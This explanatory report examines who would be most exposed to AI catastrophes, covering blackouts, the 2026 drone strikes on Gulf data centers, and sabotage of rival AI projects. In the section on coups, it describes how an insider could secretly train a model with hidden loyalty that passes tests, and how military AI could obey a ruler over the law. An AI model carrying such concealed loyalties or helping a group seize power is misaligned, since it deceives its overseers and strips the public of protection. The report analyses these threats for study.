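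Old equipment can sometimes be safer because staff can operate it by hand. In 2015 hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches manually. Jehn and colleagues favored grids that staff can still run manually for this reason when they reviewed which countries could best withstand a catastrophe. A country with newer, highly automated equipment may not be able to restore power this way.

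### When the power stays off

If the internet failed but the electricity stayed on, lights and taps would mostly keep working, but card payments, bank transfers and shops' orders to their warehouses might stop. A power failure would stop all of these and much else.

Card readers, cash machines and fuel pumps need electricity, so people would immediately have trouble buying things or driving away. Phone masts would run on batteries for a few hours. Water would last longer where it flows downhill from a tank, but pumps have to refill the tank. Pumps also lift water to the upper floors of tall buildings and carry sewage away. After a day or so, many residents might have no running water or working toilets.

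Hospitals have diesel generators, usually with fuel for a few days. After that, hospitals need deliveries by road from depots with the same problems. They also need water. A patient with kidney failure typically needs dialysis three times a week, and each session uses more than 100 liters of water.

Supermarkets would begin to run out of food within days, sooner if people panicked. Refrigerated food would spoil first. Silos a few hundred miles away might hold plenty of grain, but getting it to a city would take fuel, working mills and some way for the people along the route to communicate and be paid.

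A blackout would kill many people in rich countries partly because health systems there have kept alive people who need ongoing treatment. People on dialysis need electricity every week, those on home ventilators need it every hour, and people with type 1 diabetes need a steady supply of insulin. In the poorest countries, a blackout would kill fewer people with these conditions because many have already died for lack of treatment.

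No large, rich country has ever lost power for months, so any estimate of the death toll from such a blackout would be mostly guesswork. A blackout of a few days kills some people but falls far short of a partial catastrophe. To become one, it would have to cover a large area and outlast the reserves of water, fuel and food.

### A city and a village

The table compares a family in a city apartment with a family in a farming village that has little electricity.

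| Need | Apartment in a wired city | Farming village |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Stops when the pumps stop | Wells and hand pumps keep working |
| Food | Shops run out within days | Stored grain lasts for weeks or months |
| Payments | Cards and banking apps fail at once | Cash and credit between neighbors still work |
| Medical care | Good, until the generators run out of fuel | Poor to begin with, and worse once medicines run out |
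| Fuel | Needed immediately for generators and trucks | Needed mainly at planting and harvest |

In the first few weeks, the village has the advantage in almost every row. But many poor villages are more connected than this one. Farmers in much of India irrigate their fields with electric pumps, and in Kenya people who have never had a bank account pay each other by phone. A village can also run short of grain just before the harvest, when a failed delivery could do a lot of harm.

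Within the same city, though, poor people may be more at risk than rich people. A rich family is more likely to have a full pantry, a generator, and a car with enough fuel to reach a house in the country. A poor family that buys food each day with that day's wages has no reserve. People in the slums of Lagos or Karachi may be used to power cuts, but they depend on food delivered from outside the city and don't have a rich person's savings, so they may be the most exposed group of all.

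### Repair and imports

Rich countries are also better at ending a blackout because they have more engineers, more spare parts and specialists who can remove an attacker from a network. The speed of repair could matter more than how much people depend on the power.

Suppose, for illustration, that a city gets through the first week of a blackout on its reserves and then loses one resident in 1,000 each week until power returns. A village loses one in 10,000 each week until deliveries of fuel and medicine resume. If the city's power returns after two weeks and the village's deliveries resume after 20, the city loses one resident in 1,000 and the village loses two in 1,000. The city would lose a larger share of its residents than the village only if its blackout lasted more than three weeks.

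The village's losses in this example come from its dependence on imports. Many poor countries buy most of their refined fuel, fertilizer and medicine from abroad, so a village with no computers may still depend on a refinery, a port and a drug factory that need them to run. If a cyberattack shut these down in the countries that supply it, the effects would reach the village later, perhaps as a poor harvest the following year, when the rich country might already have recovered.

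Rich countries could lose their advantage in repair if an attack destroyed many large transformers at once. No country keeps enough spares to rebuild its whole grid, and new ones take a long time to make. Even so, rich countries would probably outbid poor ones for the few available, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines. Rich cities might then be the first to suffer, while poor countries suffer the longest.

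### The strikes of March 1, 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, rents computing power and storage to companies and governments. Before dawn on March 1, 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began a major assault on Iran, Iranian Shahed drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

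It isn't certain that Iran meant to hit Amazon's data center in Bahrain. AWS said that a drone had landed nearby, but Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack was deliberate and meant to find out how such centers helped the enemy's military and intelligence work (reported in Kahn (2026), *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard later claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

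The American military does use AWS. According to Kahn, several news organizations reported that the military had used Anthropic's AI model Claude, running on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. But it probably did not run Claude in these buildings. A doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech points out that the United States requires cloud companies to keep military data on American soil or on its own bases unless they get special permission. He suspects that Iran hit the data centers partly because they were large, fragile and undefended. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and some of those that got through hit airports and hotels.

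*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, gives three possible motives for the strikes. Iran may have wanted to frighten off investors in the Gulf and lower the value of American technology companies. It may have hoped to disrupt military computing, though it is very unlikely to have known whether these sites did any. Or it may have wanted to make ordinary people feel the war by interrupting their daily lives.

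Iran's drone strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the Gulf interrupted daily life in the UAE. About 60 AWS services failed, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists problems at two large banks, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD, the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay, and the ride-hailing service Careem. Millions of people in the UAE couldn't pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balance, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*. The country has only about 11 million inhabitants. Nearly nine in ten are foreigners, many of whom rely on these apps to manage their wages.

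There is no sign that anyone died in the data centers. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) notes that AWS did not disclose whether any staff were hurt, and the news site Tech Economy found no reports of casualties from AWS or local authorities. These accounts also don't mention any deaths caused by the loss of services. Most people still had electricity and water, and people who can't order food through an app can usually buy it in a shop.

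### Why backups worked for most customers

AWS can normally lose a building without its customers noticing. It divides the world into 39 regions, and each region into at least three zones that can take over from one another. The zones in a region are far enough apart to escape the same fire or flood, but they are all within 100 kilometers of each other, so a country that can send drones to one can usually send them to the rest. Mike Chapple, a computing professor quoted by Chan, said that if several data centers fail together, the others may not have the capacity for all the work.

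AWS advised its customers to move to other parts of the world, and most eventually did. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company announced in September that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively out of service. Customers who had copies elsewhere were delayed, but those who didn't lost their data permanently.

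Keeping a copy of data abroad costs money and takes planning, and some governments don't allow sensitive data to leave the country. RUSI contrasts this policy with Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services while under Russian attack, and Estonia, which keeps a copy of important state data in another country. RUSI adds that most governments don't know which data centers their essential services depend on. Rich countries share this weakness in state capacity, though they can correct it more easily.

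Undersea cables are harder to back up than data. Kahn reports that 17 of them run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. If an attacker cut many of these cables, people in East Africa or South Asia could lose access to undamaged data centers, even though they had no part in the conflict and might live thousands of miles from it.

### What has happened since

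On March 11, a missile hit a data center in Tehran belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah. The United States or Israel apparently fired it, according to the researcher at Georgia Tech. On March 31, Iranian state media threatened a dozen American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia. Another drone reportedly struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain the next day, and on April 2 Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai.

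The threats continued after the attacks stopped. In October, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV warned that further American aggression could endanger data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables across the region (*Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia*, 2026). On November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack American-linked data centers if the United States resumed its strikes. He promised "the greatest economic crisis of the century" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*) and said no American family's wealth would escape the effects (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

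The March attacks suggest that this is an exaggeration. Chan describes the disruption as "localized and limited" compared with earlier software failures at AWS, which affected users worldwide. But companies are building much larger AI facilities in the Gulf, and losing those could hurt investors badly. If American share prices fell as a result, though, most of the people who lost money would be in no physical danger.

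The UAE is considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That would protect the computers, and perhaps the staff, from drones. But the data centers would still need to release heat and draw power, and the equipment for this could remain exposed. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, observed that destroying some of a data center's cooling units can be enough to shut it down.

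### Data centers as targets in a contest over AI

Iran attacked data centers that were within its reach during a war fought over other issues. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to have a more direct reason to attack data centers in future, which is to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would try to sabotage a rival's project if the rival were close to building superintelligence. If the rival kept control of the AI, it might gain overwhelming military power, and if it lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. The government would find both outcomes intolerable. Because the rival knows it would face sabotage, it may decide not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because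 both would be destroyed.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the sabotage as a ladder. A government would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data center or a nearby power plant. If that failed, it might bomb them. The highest rung is threatening targets unrelated to AI, which could lead to a general war. They doubt that bombing would be necessary, since hacking should be enough.

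*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and firing them at a nuclear power's data center could lead to nuclear war. Better defenses against hackers would thus push governments toward deadlier attacks. The paper also argues that AI development may eventually not need large data centers at all, leaving attackers no obvious building to destroy.

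The March strikes support Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that data centers above ground are hard to defend, since fairly cheap drones disabled several. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to distinguish dangerous AI projects from data centers that serve ordinary customers, but the strikes are less encouraging about such restraint, since Iran hit buildings that ran taxi and banking apps. RUSI explains that the distinction is difficult even for a country that wants to make it, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers and can move a customer's work between buildings without outsiders noticing. Under the laws of war, a military may attack a site with both civilian and military uses only if the expected military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians, but it may be unable to judge either the benefit or the harm.

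### Neighbors, staff and distant users

A direct hit on a data center is most dangerous to the people inside it. A finished data center needs few staff for its size, so a strike on one would probably kill few people. A site under construction can have thousands of workers, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that Rezaei's threat targeted data centers still being built. In the Gulf, most construction workers are migrants from poorer countries. They would be in far greater danger than the engineers in California who will use the computers.

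People who live near AI companies do not necessarily live near their data centers. Amazon has its headquarters in Seattle, but according to Haranas it announced about $18 billion of data center projects in 2026 alone in Louisiana, one of the poorest American states. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with their missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Those killed would be rural people who had little say in the projects and might get little of the profit.

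Building data centers in remote places would not protect people who rely on the same power plant. An attacker who destroyed the plant to shut down a data center could also cut off electricity to homes, hospitals and water pumps for many miles around. A nearby community would be safer in this respect if the data center had its own power supply instead of drawing on the public grid.

Dependence on networks could cause more deaths than proximity to a data center, even though each distant user faces a much smaller risk, because there are many more distant users. Suppose missiles hit a data center and its power plant, killing half of the 1,000 people who work there or live beside it. Suppose also that 10 million people elsewhere lose important services, and that one in 10,000 of them dies as a result. Then 500 people die near the site and 1,000 die far away, although each person near the site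 was 5,000 times as likely to die as each distant user.

Neither number is close to the scale of a partial catastrophe. An attack on data centers would kill that many people only if it led to something larger, such as a long blackout across several countries or a nuclear war. In a nuclear war, living beside a data center would affect a person's risk much less than living in a country with nuclear weapons.

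### What experts rated as vulnerable

In a Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is vulnerable to AI risks. The study ran three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. They rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as the "exposure and sensitivity" of a group to a particular AI risk. Exposure is how much the group's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them, and sensitivity is how much harm the group would suffer if the danger materialized. Experts rated seven groups and 14 sectors of the economy on a scale from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable).

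For nearly all of the 24 risks, the median rating was 4 or 5 both for AI users and for "affected stakeholders" (members of the public and others whom AI affects indirectly). AI developers typically received 3 or 4, because they could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply computing power and data received the lowest ratings, usually 2, but scored higher for a few risks, including weapons and cyberattacks.

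The experts gave those ratings a few months before Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers. Amazon remained very profitable and most of its customers recovered, so the attacks don't show that the ratings were wrong. But a company's buildings and the people in them can be in danger even when its business is not.

The experts considered the information, finance and national security sectors the most vulnerable. Health care scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants, the arts, and a combined category of farming, mining, construction and manufacturing scored only 2 or 3, because they use less AI.

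These ratings measure how deeply AI has entered a sector, not how many people would die if the sector failed, so they offer only limited support for the idea that connected places have more to lose. Finance can lose large sums without anyone dying, while a failure in farming could starve people. Electricity and water supply have no separate category because the study grouped utilities with shops and transport.

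The study also can't show whether people in rich or poor countries are more exposed, because it grouped people by role rather than by where they live or what they earn. Of the experts who gave a region, 91 were from North America and two from Africa, so the panel had little experience of how AI might affect the poorest places.

In the severity ratings, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 12 percent if governments and companies took sensible precautions. But the study counted financial losses and widespread power cuts as well as deaths, so a short blackout across Europe could qualify as a catastrophe even if it killed few people. The 21 percent also covers engineered germs and autonomous weapons, so it isn't an estimate of the danger from cyberattacks alone.

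### Exposure to automation

When economists write about the "AI exposure" of jobs, they often mean how many of a job's tasks AI could do or help a worker do faster, rather than exposure to catastrophic risk. Translators and programmers tend to score high, and roofers and cooks low. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the worker will lose the job, since AI may make her more productive.

A translator whose job AI can do is not necessarily more likely to die in an AI catastrophe, and in some cases her risk may be lower. Many of the jobs that AI can do are done at a computer, so people can work from home during an epidemic, while cooks and nurses have to meet other people. After a cyberattack on the power grid, the translator could wait for the lights to come back on, while a line worker, few of whose tasks can be automated yet, would be out repairing cables in dangerous conditions.

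Automation could still affect survival through income. A call-center worker in the Philippines who loses her job to a chatbot is in no immediate danger, but her family may use up its savings and move somewhere cheaper and more crowded. They would then be less able to stay home during a later epidemic or pay higher prices during a food shortage.

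## Seizures of power: who would be left unprotected

A call-center worker who loses her job to a chatbot loses her wages and also the ability to pressure her employer by threatening to quit or strike. Her government has a reason to keep people like her reasonably content while it needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did all this work, a few people could take control of a country, or even most of the world, and everyone else would have little means of stopping them. Most people might survive, but without rights or any say in how they live.

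### A coup with very few people

Overthrowing a government normally takes many people, and any of them can refuse to help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power without that help. If machines do the fighting and run the ministries, the plotters only have to control those machines.

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how a person or small group might gain control of military AI. A head of state could have developers build military AI that obeys him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to work normally. If the company used that model to build later ones, they might secretly serve him too, and armies and ministries might install them without knowing. A group with far better hacking tools than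 anyone else could break into military systems that others had built.

The plotters would then order these systems to seize the capital or disable the forces defending it. They might not need many systems, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Past rulers still needed generals, spies and senior officials, who could turn against them. A new ruler with loyal AI doing those jobs would be much harder to remove.

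Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies can test AI systems before relying on them. But 80,000 Hours warns that even rigorous tests could miss a system's hidden loyalty, and that competition between countries might lead armies to rush the testing. AI companies also have rules against this kind of misuse. According to *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how readily language models help users gain power over others, Anthropic prohibits helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI prohibits eroding civic participation. Such rules restrain a company's customers better than its leaders, who could train a model to ignore the rules.

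A coup in one country would leave most of humanity outside the plotters' control. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call a concentration of power extreme only if AI helps a small group severely and irreversibly disempower a majority of the world's people. To do that, the group would probably need to control a country that dominates all the others.

One country could come to dominate the world through economic growth. No country now produces more than a quarter of the world's output. One that started with a quarter and grew by 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, would produce 99 percent after about 25 years. Its rivals would have a long time to copy its technology or attack it, so this route looks less likely than a coup in a single country.

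### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. It holds that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they can't function without people. About 60 percent of US output goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend.

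If AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, companies that keep their workers will lose business to companies that don't. Wages will then shrink, and companies will have less reason to make things for ordinary people. The government will collect more of its taxes from AI profits, so it will gain less from educating its citizens or keeping them healthy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, where rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to the public.

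People could still protest, but governments would have less to fear from protests. Soldiers and police officers may refuse to fire on a crowd, a risk that governments could probably avoid by using automated weapons. Governments could also use AI to predict protests and break them up early. Laws that AI drafts and interprets might become so complicated that citizens couldn't challenge them without AI's help.

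Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they now rely on income from a government that no longer depends on them.

Norway is a partial counterexample, because it earns a lot from oil and gas and remains a healthy democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state gets its money. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and tax offices, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI did those jobs too.

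*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters who saw their wages falling might interrupt that progress while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. That is plausible, but workers could still win such a political contest, at least in countries with free elections.

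People can lose influence without suffering a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse version, similar to Critch and Tsimerman's robot economy, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live. If this stopped short of extinction, a family that owned farmland would last longer than one that paid rent.

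### Whose protections would fail

The citizens of a country where a coup happens have the most to lose at first. According to Stead and Hobbs, three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Americans may therefore be more exposed than most people to a coup by someone inside the AI industry. But if the new rulers went on to dominate other countries, foreigners might be worse off than Americans. The girl in Azerbaijan has never had a vote or legal rights in the United States, so she would have even less claim on its new rulers than Americans would.

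People in weaker states could lose their freedom to their own governments. Abungu and colleagues point out that many countries in the Global South have only recently escaped dictatorship. In 1977 only four countries in Latin America were not dictatorships, and by 1980 about 25 of 45 African countries had lived under military or one-party rule. Many countries in the Global South still lack data protection laws, and their civic groups are often short of money or under government influence. Governments in countries such as Uganda and Zimbabwe reportedly already use AI to monitor journalists, activists and politicians. A ruler could do this without a domestic AI industry by buying the systems abroad.

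However, people in free countries may be more exposed if exposure is measured by what they would lose. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so a coup can't take those from them. It could take away their hope that the dictator will die or that his soldiers will refuse to shoot. That is a serious loss, but a Norwegian would lose the same hope and many rights as well.

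Minorities already have less protection than the majority. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a government can't do too much harm to the groups that supply its soldiers and police, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. A minority that the army doesn't recruit from has to rely on the conscience of individual soldiers, and automated forces would remove even that protection. The majority would lose its protection too, but a regime that wanted someone to blame would probably still start with the minority. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and ethnic Vietnamese and Cham Muslims died at higher rates than the Khmer majority.

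Protection could even depend on language. *PowerBench* cites a 2026 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, who found that eight AI models, including American ones, favored democratic values but became more favorable to authoritarian figures when users wrote in Mandarin. This finding suggests that a safeguard that works in English may be weaker in other languages, although favoring a leader is different from helping one seize power.

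People who live by wages would lose income and bargaining power together. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* warns that after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human work), the share of income going to owners of capital could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain. Governments could respond by paying everyone a basic income, but a government can tax only the profits within its reach, and Abungu and colleagues expect most of the profits to go to rich countries and China. They also expect robots to take over manufacturing that companies now send to poor countries for the cheap labor. A garment worker in Bangladesh could lose her job to a factory in Ohio and have no claim on any basic income paid to Ohio's residents.

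### Who might gain

An epidemic or a famine leaves almost everyone worse off, and the luckiest people only keep what they have. A group that seizes power gains what others lose, and possibly much of the new wealth from AI. A seizure of power is therefore the most unequal kind of AI catastrophe, if we compare the rulers with everyone else.

Exposure might be surprisingly equal among everyone outside the ruling group. 80,000 Hours expects most of today's powerful people to lose as well, because very few would end up in charge. If ten people ruled the world, a surgeon in Boston and a farmer in Malawi would both live at their mercy, and any difference in comfort between the two would last only as long as the rulers allowed it.

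Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two changes that bear on whether today's rich would keep their advantage. *Concentration* means that wealth or power becomes more unequally distributed, and in the extreme case one person owns everything. *Permutation* means that a person's present rank stops predicting their future rank. Both could happen together, for example if an unknown engineer ended up with most of the world's wealth. Bostrom and colleagues claim that advanced AI makes extreme versions of both more likely, but not that either is likely.

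*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces workers will entrench people who are already powerful, because they own the factories and data centers and would no longer need anyone else's labor. The argument is convincing about owners as a class, but less so about any particular owner.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares today's owners with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Their capital was land, and factories offered much higher returns. Industrialists could start with a small loan and reinvest their profits, so aristocrats could not buy a share of every new business. A modern investor who owns a little of every large company has a similar problem, since the next dominant company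 may be a startup that isn't selling shares to the public.

A reader objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only families that still have titles and misses most of the old landowning class. Either way, the aristocrats' decline was slow, and in many countries peaceful. Bostrom and colleagues note that owners may have no time to move their money if AI changes the economy quickly, and that spreading investments widely offers little protection against someone who ignores contracts and property rights. The leader of a coup could confiscate a billionaire's shares.

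Wealth would protect people better against a gradual loss of influence than against a coup. In a coup, a personal connection to the winners might matter more, but nobody can know in advance who they will be. Even a programmer in San Francisco who helped build the AI might be no safer than other people, because her employer could replace her with it.

If everyone swapped places by lottery, a poor person could expect to come out ahead, having less to lose and more to gain. But if the reshuffle also concentrated power, nearly everyone would lose. Bostrom and colleagues add that most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives.

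### Worse than death

A count of deaths leaves out harm to survivors. Some people under a cruel and permanent regime might wish they had died. Dictators have always died eventually, but AI could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence might soon make it possible to stop aging. That would be a great benefit in a free society, but under a cruel regime it could prolong people's oppression indefinitely.

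There are reasons to expect something milder, though 80,000 Hours doesn't find them especially convincing. When machines do every job better than people, nobody gains economically from keeping slaves. 80,000 Hours notes that dictators torture and censor partly because they fear losing power, so one who could never lose it would have less reason to. He might also be rich enough to make everyone comfortable at almost no cost to himself. But some people enjoy dominating others or hate particular groups, and those who seize power may be more likely than most to do so.

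The formula for exposure can include such losses if it weights each person's fate by how bad it would be compared with death, which has a weight of 1. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone seizes power. If life under the new regime would be half as bad as death for a person, this is equivalent to a 1 percent chance of dying. For a member of a persecuted group whose fate would be twice as bad as death, it is equivalent to a 4 percent chance. The ruler's friends would have a negative weight because they would gain. The weights are hard to choose, but most people living under dictatorships today clearly want to go on living, so life under an ordinary dictatorship should have a weight much lower than 1.

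Researchers disagree about whether to call such outcomes catastrophes. LEAP's definition counts only deaths. Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if people live comfortably, because humanity would lose the ability to choose its own future. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave the centralization of power an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 11 percent with sensible precautions. That category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so neither figure is the chance of a worldwide dictatorship.

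*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, and that anyone who predicts that it will lead to one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. This is a sensible test, but for an individual's exposure it should also require that the harm to that person be comparable to death. Mass killing, enslavement and permanent imprisonment would meet that requirement, but losing a job or having less influence in a richer world would not.

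If only deaths count, the risk from a seizure of power falls mainly on dissidents, minorities and people in countries that the new rulers attack. If enslavement and lasting terror also count, the risk extends to almost everyone outside the ruling group, including many people whose money would protect them from an epidemic or a famine. Rich and poor would then be more equally exposed, but the gap between the rulers and everyone else would be larger than if only deaths were counted.

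## Private and public shelters

Wealthy people can buy a house in a remote country, a bunker beneath it, several years of food, and guards. Some people who build or finance AI have bought at least some of these. Whether these would keep them alive depends on the hazard, how much warning they get, and whether other people try to get in. A few governments provide shelter space for nearly all residents, regardless of income.

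### What technologists have bought

In 2016 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told the New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. He said he also had land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to (SFist, 2016). His backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. He later told Business Insider that most people with such worries don't expect the world to end, but see "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for".

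Journalists still repeat this list as if it were new. RBC's *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in Der Spiegel, has Altman stocking up on weapons, gold and medicine in the present tense. When an interviewer asked him in October 2023 whether he had a bunker, he said he had "structures" but wouldn't call them that. Business Insider reports that he then called the question ridiculous and said, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong." (AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

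Also in 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The journalist Karen Hao reported the remark in her book *Empire of AI*, relying on people who were present. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that he thought governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology, so the scientists who built it would need protection. Entering the bunker would be optional. The danger he had in mind comes from working on AI, so the girl in Azerbaijan would not face it. BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* notes that it's unclear whom he meant by "we", and no public report shows that OpenAI built a bunker.

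Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, is building a shelter of about 5,000 square feet on his estate in Hawaii. According to the BBC, it will have its own energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg denies that it is a doomsday bunker and compares it to a basement. Thiel's refuge is less certain than many accounts suggest. RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality* reports that he planned a large complex in the hills of New Zealand's South Island, but the authorities refused permission because it would spoil the landscape.

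The claim that half of all billionaires have a bunker comes from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. In 2017 he guessed that more than 50 percent of Silicon Valley billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", according to Fox News' *Tech billionaires reportedly stock up on apocalypse insurance*. He wasn't reporting a survey, and the term could include a holiday home in New Zealand. The BBC applied his guess to the "super-wealthy" in general.

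Many of these buyers were preparing mainly for dangers other than AI turning on humanity. The journalist Evan Osnos, who interviewed several of them for the New Yorker, said in Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday* that they worried about earthquakes, pandemics, a breakdown of government, and angry people whose jobs AI had taken. Rich people are more likely than poor people to be targets of that anger, so some of their spending only offsets a danger that their wealth creates.

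### Blast and fallout

Switzerland has built more shelters per resident than any other country, and its designs show what a shelter needs to protect people from nuclear weapons. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population* describes a reinforced concrete shell with blast doors, an emergency exit, and a fan that draws in air through filters for radioactive dust, germs and poison gas. The fan keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out instead of in.

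Radiation from fallout fades quickly at first. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. A dose rate of 100 units an hour one hour after the explosion would fall to 10 after seven hours, about 1 after two days and about 0.1 after two weeks. People therefore gain most from staying inside for the first few days, and in most places two weeks would be enough. An ordinary basement cuts the dose about tenfold and thick concrete cuts it more than a hundredfold, so someone with a plain cellar has much of the benefit of shelter, while people in shacks with metal roofs have almost none.

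Air is a more urgent problem than food. The Texas company Rising S sells an 8-by-12-foot bunker for about $40,000. With a seven-foot ceiling, it would hold about 19 cubic meters of air. Four resting people breathe out roughly 0.08 cubic meters of carbon dioxide an hour. If the ventilation failed, the gas would reach 3 percent of the air in about seven hours, enough to cause headaches and labored breathing. Water is the next most urgent need. The Swiss authorities advise people to store nine liters each, which lasts three days at three liters a day. Two weeks would require 42 liters per person.

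No shelter of this kind reliably survives a nuclear explosion directly overhead, and Swiss planners expect only partial protection against direct hits from large conventional weapons. Fire can also kill people in shelters that bombs don't hit. When British bombers caused a firestorm in Hamburg in 1943, heat and carbon monoxide killed many people in such basement shelters. A shelter in a burning city may therefore be less safe than a cellar in a village. Physicists have measured how well concrete blocks radiation, but any estimate of how many lives shelters would save in a nuclear war is a guess, because the number depends on where people are when the bombs explode.

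### Epidemics

In an epidemic, a shelter has to keep infected people out for months, perhaps for more than a year if the occupants are waiting for a vaccine. A house with a full pantry and no visitors would protect people about as well as a concrete bunker against most viruses, because outdoor air carries very little virus into a home.

Large shelters could even be dangerous. The Survival Condo, a set of luxury apartments in a former missile silo in Kansas, has room for 75 people. If each of them has a 1 percent chance of being infected on arrival, the chance that at least one brings in the virus is 53 percent, compared with 4 percent for a family of four. The managers could isolate each newcomer for two weeks, but only if they had separate rooms with separate ventilation. The risk would be even higher in a public shelter with hundreds of bunk beds.

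Isolation protected islands well during COVID-19, but no one has measured how well it protects private retreats, where a delivery driver or a guard returning from leave could break the isolation.

Biosecurity researchers have turned to cheaper equipment that people could use at home or at work. A reusable rubber respirator that covers the nose and mouth costs roughly $30 with filters. US workplace rules assume that one that fits properly cuts what the wearer inhales to a tenth. How consistently people wear it matters more than having a better one. The share of germs a person still inhales is:

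(1 − w) + w / F

Here w is the share of the exposure during which the person wears the respirator, and F is the factor by which it reduces what they inhale. Someone who wears a respirator with a factor of 10 for 80 percent of the exposure inhales 28 percent of the germs they would inhale without it. A respirator with a factor of 100, worn for the same time, lowers this only to 21 percent. Wearing the factor-10 respirator for 95 percent of the exposure lowers it to 14.5 percent.

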